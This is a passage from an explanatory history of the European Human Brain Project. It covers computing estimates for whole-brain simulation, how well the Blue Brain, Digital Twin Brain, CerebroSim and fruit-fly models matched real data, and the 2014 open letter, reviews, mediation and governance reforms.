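Dudai and Evers also asked whether such a copy could be conscious. According to Technology Networks' *Brain simulation raises questions*, they said this depends on whether consciousness needs biological matter or only the right organisation. If organisation is enough, the virtual experiments would be less appealing, since the reasons against experimenting on people might also apply to the copy.

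The philosophers Haueis and Slaby raised a different worry in *Brain in the Shell* (2015), about what would happen to neuroscience if the plan worked. They thought researchers would gradually neglect what makes the brain a living organ, such as its evolutionary history, its chemistry and the variation between its cells, in favour of whatever a computer can represent. Scientists would then use each model's output to improve the next, with fewer and fewer checks against tissue. Critics might complain that nobody had compared the simulations with experiments, and the modellers could answer that simulations allow a degree of control that experiments never had. Haueis and Slaby admitted that some of this was speculative. Markram and Einevoll and colleagues all describe comparison with experiments as essential, so the worry is whether the project would do it after cutting back its own laboratory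 work.

### Memory, computing power and data

The size of the computer was the easiest part of the plan to work out. In the simplest kind of model, a program has to store the identity of the receiving neuron (8 bytes), the strength of the connection (4 bytes) and the delay before the signal arrives (4 bytes), which makes 16 bytes per synapse. A synapse whose state changes from moment to moment, or that can learn, needs more, and 100 bytes is a reasonable guess.

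Markram's figures were 89 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or about 1,100 synapses per neuron. This looks low beside the 8,000 in the HBP's hippocampus map, but most human neurons are very small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with only a handful of inputs each. A more generous estimate of 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each gives ten times as many. The memory needed, in petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), is the number of synapses multiplied by the bytes for each:

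| Stored for each synapse | Bytes | 100 trillion synapses | 1,000 trillion synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength only | 4 | 0.4 petabytes | 4 petabytes |
| Strength, delay and receiving neuron | 16 | 1.6 petabytes | 16 petabytes |
| The same, plus changing state | 100 | 10 petabytes | 100 petabytes |

If a detailed model also used one megabyte for the branches and ion channels of each cell, 89 billion cells would take another 89 petabytes. Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *European Researchers Model the Human Brain* (2015) mentions brain researchers' plans on the same scale, for data sets that would need tens of petabytes of main memory.

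These numbers fit the 2012 plan. A chart in Markram's article started with a single neuron in 2005, followed by a column of 10,000 neurons in 2008, 100 columns in 2011, a rodent brain 100 times larger in 2014 and a human brain 1,000 times larger again in 2023, which works out to 100 billion neurons. The chart's scales ended at exascale for speed and an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) for memory, so even the largest estimates above fit on it. The speed is plausible too. Markram thought a petascale machine, about a thousandth as fast as an exascale one, could handle a rat brain. A human brain has 445 times as many neurons, so by simple scaling it would need a little under half the speed of an exascale machine.

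Markram expected the first exascale machines around 2020. The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022 with about nine petabytes of memory, enough for the simpler models in the table but not for the most detailed ones. Missing by two years is very good for a forecast made ten years ahead, but the forecast was fairly safe, because supercomputers had been getting faster steadily for decades and governments wanted them for many purposes. TOP500's *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing* said that exascale machines would eventually arrive without the HBP. The project's own research was on things that brain simulation needed and other users might not, including much more memory.

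The chart had no scale for biological data. Nobody could have drawn one, because the rate at which biologists measure synapse strengths or discover types of neuron followed no steady trend. Each kind of measurement needs its own technique, and ethical rules prevent many experiments on people. According to Haueis and Slaby, the HBP's planning documents dealt with this by asserting that neuroscientists had already produced most of the necessary data, whereas most specialists thought much of it was missing.

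Mapping the wiring alone would be an enormous job. HBP scientists estimated that electron-microscope images of a whole human brain would take up more than an exabyte (Medical Xpress, 2021), over 100 times the 10 petabytes that a fairly detailed model of the same brain might need while running. Like the 1986 map of the worm's wiring, the finished map would not show the strengths of the connections.

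Computing power did grow faster than the data needed for such models. After the HBP began, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a model with 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connection parameters. According to *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, the team had to estimate those parameters.

### How much detail is enough

Supporters of simulation also disagreed about how much detail to include. Markram once wrote a furious letter about a rival simulation led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM, which used much simpler neurons than Blue Brain's. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, taken from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, discusses the quarrel. In the simplest model in the book, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Seung wrote that this approximates many neurons well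 but fails badly for some. Modha also expected less from simulation than Markram did. According to *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition*, Modha's team did not expect thinking to emerge from a simulation by itself, and saw the simulator as a place to work out theories.

By 2019 the HBP's own modellers were closer to Modha's view. Einevoll and colleagues wrote that more biological detail does not by itself make a model more realistic. Simple model neurons with no branches can reproduce extremely well the pulses that real cells produce when an experimenter injects current into them. Einevoll and colleagues wanted simulators for detailed neurons, simple neurons and whole populations, so that researchers could choose according to their question. Frégnac, citing a review by Christof Koch and Michael Buice, went further and argued that much of the fine detail in Blue Brain's column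 was probably irrelevant to some of its main predictions.

Only experiments can show how much detail a model of the brain needs, and whether Markram's rules correctly predict what nobody has measured. Modellers would have to build the same circuit at several levels of detail, predict measurements they had not used to build it, and then have someone make those measurements. No experiment was needed to show that a matching rhythm does not prove a model right, or to calculate the size of the computer.

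## What the simulations have shown

In October 2015, eight months after the HBP's board dissolved Markram's executive committee, his Blue Brain team published a simulation of a tiny piece of rat cortex, the first full test of his rules for filling in missing data. Teams outside the HBP have since simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but nobody has yet validated a neuron-level model of a whole human brain.

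### A piece of rat cortex

Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, described a virtual copy of 0.29 cubic millimetres of brain tissue from two-week-old rats, about the size of a coarse grain of sand. The tissue is from the area that processes touch from the hind legs. The copy has about 31,000 neurons, which form about 8 million connections through 37 million synapses, because two connected neurons usually touch in several places.

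The team recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Experts could sort 2,052 of them by shape, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. The 55 types of shape and 11 patterns of firing combined into 207 types of neuron. A thousand tracings were too few to fill the simulated tissue with varied cells, so the software made more by altering the angles and lengths of branches. *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles*, a study of a relay station deep in the mouse brain, used the same method to turn 157 measured shapes into 92,970.

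The 55 types of cell allow 3,025 possible types of connection. The software ruled out pairs whose branches could not meet, which left 1,941. *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal* (Ramaswamy, Courcol et al., 2015), a companion paper by the same team, reports that biologists had studied only around 1% of these in experiments, or about 19. The team therefore had to infer the rest.

To infer the wiring, the software placed the virtual neurons in the tissue and found every point where one neuron's axon (its output fibre) passed close to another's dendrites (the branches that receive signals). It found about 638 million such points and deleted about 94% of them, following rules that made the number of synapses per connection and their spacing along the axon match measurements. To set synapse strengths, the team averaged the few good measurements within broad classes, such as excitatory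 cells acting on inhibitory ones, and gave each connection type without data the average for its class.

### How well the copy matched real tissue

The best anatomical check was a count of synapses. The team calculated that the tissue should contain about 184 million synapses, including those from neurons outside it. A separate electron-microscope study gave 182 million for the same volume.

The strengths of the simulated connections matched laboratory results less well. At first the virtual neurons responded too weakly to one another. The team concluded that published measurements of synapse strength were too low, and raised the values about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. It then tested the corrected values on ten types of connection that it had not used to set them. The correlation with laboratory results was 0.6, which means the model accounted for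 about a third of the variation between types. With only ten points, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The paper's abstract states that the simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". This is a fair description of the tests on the whole circuit, which the team ran without changing the model to fit each one, but not of the synapses, because the team had already adjusted their strengths until they produced the right responses.

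The most convincing test concerned calcium, which makes synapses more likely to pass on a signal. Brain slices in the laboratory usually sit in fluid with about twice as much calcium as the fluid in a living brain. At the laboratory level, the virtual tissue fired in slow bursts, about one a second, as real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium, the firing became irregular. The team then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change. Biologists already knew that calcium affects synapses, so the direction of the effect was not a great surprise, but the team had made the prediction before it did the experiment.

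It also tried to reproduce several published experiments on living animals. In one, experimenters had moved a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat and recorded which cells responded. The virtual cells responded in roughly the right order, with inhibitory cells first, but fewer fell silent than in the real rats. Another group had found that some neurons fire in step with their neighbours while others fire independently. The virtual tissue had both kinds, but somewhat too many of its neurons fired in step.

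These matches depended on the calcium level the team chose. It ran the comparisons close to the level at which the tissue switches between bursts and irregular firing, mostly at 1.25 millimolar (a unit of concentration). According to the paper, the level in living brains is 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. At 1.0, one of the matched effects, a repeating pattern of pulses across three neurons, disappeared. A level typical of an animal falling asleep may be reasonable for comparison with an anaesthetised rat, but it is harder to defend for an alert one.

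The virtual tissue also lacked most of its normal input, because only about 20% of the synapses in that volume come from neurons inside it. In most runs the team replaced the rest with a steady current into every cell, and in some it added fibres from the thalamus, which supply about 1% of the synapses. The model had no learning, no glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and none of the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once. It did not reproduce the slow alternation between active and silent periods seen in living cortex. Markram and colleagues thought this alternation might need connections to other parts of the brain.

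### What the critics made of it

That month, a news story in Science reported that critics of the HBP were unimpressed. One complaint was that the team had put together a lot of data without discovering anything new.

The complaint about discoveries is a little unfair, because building the model led the team to correct an anatomical measurement. Earlier studies had put the density of neurons in this kind of tissue at 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre. The team found that so few neurons could not account for the known number of synapses, counted again and got about 109,000. Markram had argued in 2012 that building a model would expose conflicts like this. But the paper does not explain what the cortex does with a touch on the leg.

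Critics also doubted the wiring rules. An electron-microscope study had recently found more synapses per connection than would be expected if neurons connected wherever their branches met. Markram and colleagues analysed their virtual tissue in the same way and got a similar result, because their rules delete connections with few synapses. This answered one objection but left open whether particular types of neuron connect preferentially to particular partners. In a much larger model of the same region, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, the Blue Brain team later tried a second version of the wiring, in which inhibitory neurons connected preferentially to certain targets. Electron microscopy had by then shown this preference, which the original rules had missed.

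### The hippocampus model

The HBP's own large reconstruction maps 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in CA1, an area of the hippocampus, in the right half of one human brain. A group based mainly in Italy published it in Nature Computational Science in 2023, the project's last year. The group took the positions of the cells from microscope images of human tissue. It described each neuron's branches as clouds of probability instead of tracing them. The clouds are denser where a branch is more likely to be, and the group connected neurons whose clouds overlapped.

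The group called the result a scaffold, meaning a list of where the cells are and which ones connect, for other modellers to use. It is a modest achievement of the kind the HBP's contracts described, and the tissue it models is human, unlike Blue Brain's. But a scaffold contains few claims about activity, so recordings can confirm or refute little of it. It also covers about one in 17,000 of the brain's neurons.

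### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

To simulate a whole human brain, modellers have had to use much simpler neurons. Blue Brain's neurons had branches and up to 13 kinds of ion channel. The usual choice for very large networks is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has no shape. It is a single voltage, V, that follows one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

Here I is the incoming current, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and the program resets V. Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024) explain in *CORTEX*, a paper on simulation software, that the equation was chosen because it needs little computing and still approximates how real neurons fire.

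The Fudan University model, the first of these to reach human size, uses such neurons. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Digital Twin Brain* a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. (Others have credited it with about 100 trillion parameters, roughly double the team's own figure.) Lyu and colleagues estimate that a human brain has 160 trillion synapses, so the model had the right number of neurons but fewer than a third of the connections.

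The team built the model from scans of one of its members, Jianfeng Feng. It divided his brain into cubes 3 millimetres across and gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter, so an average cube of cortex had about 834,000. Scans that follow the movement of water along nerve fibres showed how strongly the cubes were connected, but not the direction of the signals. The team based the wiring inside each cube of cortex on a diagram of the cat's visual cortex.

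The simulation ran on 14,012 graphics processors. When the neurons fired about seven times a second, it took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, and at 30 times a second it took 119 seconds. Simulating a day at the lower firing rate would take more than two months.

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, revised and published in 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues tested the model against scans of the same man's brain activity. These scans measure blood oxygen, which rises and falls slowly as neurons work. While he rested, the model's signals matched his with an average correlation of 0.93. This is less impressive than it looks because the team had adjusted the strengths of the synapses step by step to make the model follow those same signals, but it does show that the fitting method works.

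In a harder test, the man looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each was. The team fitted only the model's visual area to his scans and let the activity spread through the rest of the model, which kept its settings from the resting state. The correlation now averaged 0.53 across the brain, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated with his actual ratings at 0.575. These results are evidence that the large-scale wiring carries information about how activity spreads. But some of the agreement on ratings may have come from the input, since the visual signals came from scans of him looking at the same pictures.

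Even from a perfect match, the team would have learned little about individual neurons. A scan gives one number every 0.8 seconds for hundreds of thousands of neurons combined, and a huge variety of firing patterns could produce the same number, just as very different lobster circuits produced the same rhythm. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting these signals is a limited way to validate the model.

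### CerebroSim

The largest run so far came in September 2026 from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. It also used integrate-and-fire neurons and wiring probabilities from brain scans.

Feng and colleagues report a speed of 24.4 quadrillion calculations a second. This is only about 1% of the processors' theoretical maximum, because the program spends most of its time fetching data from memory and passing tiny messages between processors. The paper doesn't report how much slower than real time the simulation ran, so its speed cannot be compared with the Fudan team's.

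Feng and colleagues did not have to store the synapses, because they could regenerate them from a random-number formula whenever a neuron fired. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. The method works because the synapses never change and are random draws from known statistics, which means the wiring contains little biological information. Synapses that changed through learning, or that had been measured one by one, would have to be stored. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought biologists did not know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

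Feng and colleagues also simulated epilepsy and compared it with normal activity, using plots of 5,638 neurons from one area. Neurons in the epileptic version fired in more irregular clusters. The comparison included no data from patients' neurons. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scans, and they expect better models of blood flow to reduce it.

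Modellers can still simulate detailed neurons, but in far smaller numbers. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons.

### A fly brain with measured wiring

In a 2024 Nature paper, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the entire central brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model's neurons were as simple as those in the human-sized models, but its connections were the fly's real ones, which biologists had traced through electron-microscope images. Biologists had also predicted from these images which chemical each neuron releases, which indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. Modellers of the worm *C. elegans* often could not tell this from its wiring diagram.

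The team gave every neuron the same properties and fitted one number, the strength of a single synapse. It then switched on the virtual neurons that detect sugar and looked at which others fired, including those that make the fly extend its mouthparts to eat. It did the same for neurons that detect water, bitter tastes and touch on the antennae. Biologists can use light to switch on single types of neuron in a living fly, so the team could check the model's predictions cell by cell, partly in new experiments. About 91% of the predictions it could check were correct.

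This is the best result of any simulation discussed here, and it came from a much smaller and cheaper project. But the model's virtual neurons are silent until the experimenter switches some of them on, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out learning, hormones and direct electrical links between cells. It did well on short reflexes, in which signals pass from the senses to the muscles in a few steps, but that success may not extend to memory or sleep.

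Other teams have taken the method further. Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the measured wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown synapse strengths until it could detect motion. Its simulated neurons behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. In 2025 a team at the University of Washington simulated the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, and identified a small circuit that could generate the rhythm of walking.

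Frégnac and Laurent complained in 2014 that the HBP had no connectome to simulate. The fly results support them, since neurons with a single equation and real wiring made predictions about individual cells that the Digital Twin Brain could not make. The results also count against Markram's view that a useful model needs as much biological detail as possible. But they do not show that his rules could never stand in for a wiring diagram in a mammal, where nobody has a complete one.

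### The end of the Blue Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project closed in December 2024, after almost 20 years. Markram and some colleagues continued the work at the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that took over the software and lets researchers build and run detailed neuron models online.

Markram's 2012 chart scheduled a simulation of a whole rodent brain in cellular detail for 2014, but Blue Brain did not reach that goal. The 4.2-million-neuron model was the furthest his team got. It was a little past the chart's step for 2011 and came more than a decade after that year.

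The table compares the main simulations.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Tests on data the team had not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | Detailed | Rules, with about 1% of connection types measured | Several, with mixed results |
| HBP hippocampus (CA1), 2023 | 5 million | 40 billion | Scaffold of cell positions and connections | Overlap of typical cell shapes | Mainly anatomy |
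| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | One equation | Scans of one man, plus cat data | A picture task, with moderate agreement |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | One equation | Scans, with random synapses | No comparison with recordings |
| Fruit fly, 2024 | Over 125,000 | 50 million | One equation | Traced in a real fly | Cell by cell, about 91% correct |

Simulations have reached the number of neurons Markram promised, but not the detail. His chart put a human-sized simulation in 2023, and the Fudan team announced one that year. Its neurons had no branches or ion channels, and its synapses were generated from statistics. Nobody, including the HBP, has simulated a human brain in cellular detail or built a model of one that predicts what individual neurons will do.

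### What a simulation can show without independent tests

Builders can learn from a simulation before anyone checks it against a brain. CerebroSim shows that a computer can update 100 trillion simple synapses, and engineers can learn from how it does so. Blue Brain's team found an error in earlier cell counts because the published numbers contradicted each other.

Without a test outside the simulation, a result describes the model and may not describe the brain. As Markram and colleagues enlarged their virtual tissue, the calcium level at which it switched from bursts to irregular firing stopped changing at about 300 minicolumns (thin vertical stacks of cells), close to the size of their original block. They took this as evidence that such a block is the smallest unit the cortex needs to process information. They may be right, but they had no matching experiment on real tissue. The same paper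 lists 18 predictions about the circuit. The one about calcium is much easier to believe than most of the others because the team tested it on real slices in low-calcium fluid.

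## The 2014 open letter, the reviews and the new governance

In July 2014, nine months after the HBP began, hundreds of neuroscientists told the European Commission in an open letter that the project was "not on course". Many of them doubted that researchers could learn how a brain works by assembling one from its parts. The project leaders' decision that spring to stop funding a branch of neuroscience prompted the letter.

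### The cut to cognitive neuroscience

Cognitive neuroscientists study how the brain makes decisions, controls emotions and performs other mental tasks. In the ramp-up phase they had one of the HBP's 13 subprojects. Stanislas Dehaene, who directed a brain-imaging laboratory in Paris, led it. Markram, the neuroscientist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier formed the executive committee that ran the whole project.

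The project began planning its second phase in January 2014, three months after the launch, and in April the leaders announced a much smaller role for experiments. According to Frégnac and Laurent, they dropped research on non-human primates and limited most other experimental work to imaging human brains and compiling atlases. Such atlases show where things are in the brain, but compiling them doesn't involve testing what those things do. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reported that the committee decided at the end of May to leave cognitive neuroscience out of the second phase. Dehaene withdrew from that phase on 30 May, complaining of bureaucracy and "gobbledegook". He saw no reason to rewrite the project so soon after it had started.

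The project lost 18 laboratories along with the subproject. The critics later called this a "deletion", while Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the subproject's 18 principal investigators had resigned over the plan to dissolve it. Markram said that the project had "repositioned" the group outside its core. All three descriptions could be true. Scientists outside the core could still apply to run partnering projects if they found their own funding.

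The neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva had already withdrawn in 2012 with several colleagues. He told BBC News (*Stand-off in brain project debate*) that the plan was originally supposed to have a large theoretical part, and that many of them were worried about the increasing focus on simulations.

### The open letter

On 7 July Pouget and Zachary Mainen, who directed the neuroscience programme at the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon, sent the Commission the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), with 154 signatures. The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October.

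The signatories wrote that many laboratories had refused to join the HBP because its approach was too narrow, and that others had since left, narrowing it further. They objected to the cut and noted that a member of the project's internal scientific advisory board had resigned. The Commission was about to review the project, and the signatories expected its reviewers to find "substantial failures", especially in governance, flexibility and openness. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Mainen said that, contrary to how its leaders had sold it, the HBP had no "realistic plan for understanding brain function".

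The signatories' demands were mostly about the coming review. *Human European Brain Project*, a blog post by orso castano (2014), reproduced the list in full. They wanted a panel that represented the different approaches within neuroscience. Its members should have no part in the HBP and should declare any links to it, and the Commission should publish their names. The panel should make binding recommendations on whether to continue the project and each of its subprojects, and set up an independent way to choose partnering projects. At least one member should then serve on an external steering committee, without taking HBP money.

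If the Commission could not arrange such a review, they wanted it and the member states to move the HBP's money to grants for individual scientists, and suggested using the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research. If the Commission did not accept these terms, they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge their colleagues not to either. They wanted different people to have the power to decide whether the HBP should stop simulating brains or restore the cognitive subproject, but did not ask for either change themselves.

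The letter had over 500 signatures by 10 July, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and over 700 from scientists and students by 24 July, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014). The pace then slowed. Frégnac and Laurent counted more than 750 at the start of September, and the total eventually passed 800.

### How the project and the Commission replied

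Markram told Nature that the critics were a minority of the HBP's participants and that complaints about transparency were "entirely groundless". But the HBP's own advisory boards acknowledged that the tensions came partly from non-transparent management. Markram accepted the changes they proposed. The leaders of the 13 subprojects would elect the chair and the executive committee, committee members would serve terms of at most three years, and the chair could not also lead a subproject. Meier said his computing section was happy, and wondered whether biologists were less used than physicists to projects of this size.

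The official reply was milder. In the text printed in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the members wrote that they were "saddened" by a letter they felt divided the field, but they recognised that the signatories had important concerns and invited them to talk. They came closest to defending the cut when they wrote that the HBP was "not a funding mechanism" and could not include all worthy work at every stage.

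Markram then undid some of the goodwill by writing to the BBC that one person, Mainen, was largely behind the letter, that Mainen was one of the scientists the project had "repositioned", and that "we will no longer be taking his Open Letter seriously". The list of signatories does not support this. Of the first 154, 11 worked at Mainen's centre and eight at Pouget's university. The other 135 came from elsewhere, including well-known laboratories in most of western Europe and in Israel. Six neuroscientists who had not signed, among them Richard Morris of the University of Edinburgh, wrote to Nature expressing dismay at the leaders' reaction. Frackowiak disputed that the leaders had been dismissive and conceded only that the project could have been "more proactive" in its communication.

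The Commission's reply, included in the same blog post, came on 18 July from Robert Madelin, the official responsible for its digital policy. Madelin wrote that the exact scope of the HBP was "a matter for the project itself", and that independent experts were already evaluating the proposal for the next phase. He also pointed out that the HBP took nothing from the ERC's budget. This partly answered neuroscientists who feared that the project would take money from basic research, but it did not address the objection that the HBP had become too narrow.

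### The Commission's experts

The Commission had experts review the project twice. In September 2014, two months after the letter, one group finished evaluating the proposal for the framework agreement, which the HBP needed for any further EU money. According to Swissinfo's *Europe’s brain project is ‘back on track’*, these experts wanted cognitive neuroscience back in the project, as in the original proposal, as well as governance changes and better communication. That month Markram told some 400 participants at a meeting in Heidelberg that the project had met 90% of its first-year targets.

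In January 2015 the second group, made up of 19 experts, met for three days in Brussels to review the project's first year, according to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Commission introduces changes to HBP*. They expected the HBP's tools to "catalyse" neuroscience, but wanted more rigorous engineering of the platforms and many more outside users to help design and test them. They also called cognitive research and experiments "fundamental" to modelling the brain, which is hard to reconcile with the decision to drop them.

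The Commission published the group's findings on 3 March, and Grant quoted the main ones in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. The reviewers wanted decision-making to be "simple, fair, and transparent" and closer collaboration between the subprojects. They told the project to state its goals realistically and "to avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", and gave it until June to make the changes. Pouget said the reviewers had made exactly the critics' points. Philippe Gillet, who had become chair of the HBP's board the previous September, did not think the review was entirely negative. The HBP later told its funders that the reviewers had ranked it as "a good one".

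### The mediation report

Harsher criticism came from the mediators, a committee of 27 scientists led by Wolfgang Marquardt, who chaired the Jülich research centre in Germany. According to Stefan Theil's 2015 article in Scientific American, their 53-page report agreed with the critics almost point by point.

The European Commission (2015) stated that "the HBP itself" launched the mediation, and the HBP's slides of September 2015 credit its board of directors, which made the decision in October 2014. The board may not have felt entirely free to refuse, because the Commission's experts had just asked for new governance as well. News reports gave other accounts. Research Professional News wrote that the Commission had requested the report, and Pouget thanked the Commission for appointing a mediator. Theil wrote that Markram had started the process in March 2015, but that was the month it ended,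 and Swissinfo had reported Marquardt's appointment the previous autumn.

The same slides date both the Commission's review and the mediation report to "March 2014", which must be a slip for 2015. The HBP was only five months old in March 2014, and the same slide describes the review as covering a year of work. According to the Commission's statement, the HBP's management accepted the mediators' recommendations on 19 March 2015, after which Marquardt published the full report.

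The mediators asked for "a unique set of concrete and achievable long-term objectives", as Prospect quoted them, that the HBP could reach with the time and money it had, and wanted its leaders to re-evaluate the scientific programme to match. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), this meant breaking the planned brain simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems, each covering a particular part of the brain's anatomy or function. The mediators also wrote that the HBP had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and had suffered a "loss of scientific credibility" as a result.

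The committee's most damaging findings were about who controlled the project. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and therefore how money was distributed among 112 institutions. Several board members, including Markram, ran projects that benefited from the board's funding decisions. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards, so he helped write the advice he received. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London who was on the committee, told Theil that he could not remember a project of this size being so badly run.

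According to Research Professional News, the mediators thought the project's finances were under pressure from falling EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies' reluctance to become partners. Part of this problem had no good solution, because bringing neuroscience back would widen the programme again while the budget shrank.

Two of the 27 members dissented. Theil does not name them or give their reasons, so they may have thought the report too harsh or too lenient. The other 25 scientists agreed on a report that criticised the leaders of the organisation that had asked for it.

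### The overhaul

On 26 February 2015 the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). The vote came five days before the Commission published its review and three weeks before the mediators published theirs. The 22-member board took over the committee's decisions. By the time of Theil's article that autumn, Markram was sending a representative to internal meetings he had stopped attending, and his own management had ordered him not to talk to the press.

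After accepting the mediators' advice in March, the HBP set up a working group on governance that included directors from CERN, the European Space Agency and other large research organisations. The planned structure had a Stakeholder Board at the top, a directorate to run the project and a separate board to lead the science. External boards would advise on science and ethics. Christoph Ebell, the new executive director, told Theil that every group in the consortium, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years.

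Cognitive neuroscience returned to the HBP through a competition, in which the 18 laboratories that had left had to compete for a place like everyone else. In May 2015 the HBP opened a call for projects in systems and cognitive neuroscience, gave applicants seven weeks and chose four projects. The four shared about €8 million according to the HBP's slides, or €8.9 million according to the Commission. The larger figure was a tenth of the €89 million grant for 2016 to 2018. Applicants had to fit in with the rest of the project. In its *Guide for Applicants* (2015), the HBP asked for work with real-world applications as far as possible, such as in software, brain atlases, robotics or drug design.

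The Commission signed the new framework agreement on 30 October 2015 and said it took "full account" of the advice of its own experts and the mediators. By March 2016, Ebell (2016) was describing the "existential challenges" of 2014 and early 2015 as past. That year Katrin Amunts of the Jülich research centre became scientific research director, and she held the post until the project ended.

Ebell, the HBP's executive director, resigned in August 2018 after a change of leadership at EPFL and "differences of opinion on governance and on strategic orientations", according to a joint statement by Ebell and EPFL quoted in BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018). His deputy, Christian Fauteux, took over the coordination office for the time being. Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* reported that when the Commission signed the 2015 agreement,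 it also started a process to change the project's legal status and spread responsibility across many institutions. Almost three years later, EPFL was still the coordinating institution, and a change in its leadership could still contribute to the executive director's departure.

During these years the HBP put less emphasis on the simulated brain and more on infrastructure. After the first-year review it said its aim was to build a European infrastructure for brain research, a goal the Commission endorsed. In the 2015 slides the HBP told funders that research needs had to drive how the infrastructure was built, "or else there will be no users", and announced joint projects to tie the six platforms together. The Commission's reviewers had asked for this in January. The last phase, from 2020, was mostly about EBRAINS, the digital research infrastructure that the HBP would leave behind. Forschungszentrum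 Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020) gave the project's main objectives for the next three years as making EBRAINS part of European and global research and starting projects with outside users.

### What the critics got

The critics got most of what they wanted on governance but less on how the Commission reviews its projects. The table lists their main demands and complaints.

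| Demand or complaint in July 2014 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Publish the reviewers' names | The mediators were publicly known, but the Commission kept the names of its 2015 panel secret |
| Make the reviewers' recommendations binding | Partly. The HBP accepted the mediators' advice voluntarily, and new EU money depended on the Commission's own evaluation |
| Choose partnering projects independently of the HBP's managers | Partly. National agencies ran a joint call and paid for the first projects |
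| Create an external steering committee with no HBP money | Partly. The HBP planned external boards, but only to advise |
| Improve governance and openness | Largely met in 2015, although EPFL was still coordinating the project in 2018 |
| Reverse the cut to cognitive neuroscience | Met, with about a tenth of the core budget |
| Failing these, move the money to individual grants | Not done |

In September 2015 Mainen told Science|Business (*Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, 2015) that the mediation seemed to have gone quite well, but that he couldn't tell what the new governance would change in practice or whether the HBP would follow the scientific recommendations. He said things had gone "in the right direction but may not go far enough". The new framework agreement was still unpublished, and Dayan said nobody could know until it came out whether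 the managers had delivered what they had signed up to. He particularly wanted to know how the HBP could become a useful service to neuroscientists. Even after the Commission signed the agreement in October, some scientists were unsure about taking part.

In September 2014 Frégnac and Laurent saw three ways out of the crisis. The HBP could drop neuroscience and become a pure technology project under another name, split into two organisations, or rebuild its experimental neuroscience with proper funding, which they thought would be the hardest. The HBP compromised between the first and third options. It kept its name and a single organisation, restored some neuroscience and made infrastructure its main purpose. This would have disappointed a neuroscientist who wanted a European programme on how the brain works, but it might have pleased one who needed data and software. Dayan and Mainen fully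 supported the aim of building computational tools and mathematical models for the field.

Opinion was still divided in the project's last years. Wang and Kreyer (2023), in *Despite scientific squabbles, the decade-long Human Brain Project benefited neuroscience collaboration*, judged that it had helped researchers work together, and the Commission's final assessment was strongly positive. The French neuroscience institute NeuroPSI was more critical. Its commentary, *Le projet européen The Human Brain Project aurait-il pu mieux faire ?* ("Could the European Human Brain Project have done better?"), contends that once a large project has started and a lot of money is waiting, its leaders have reasons to carry on as planned and leave critics' questions unanswered.

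### The interests of the witnesses

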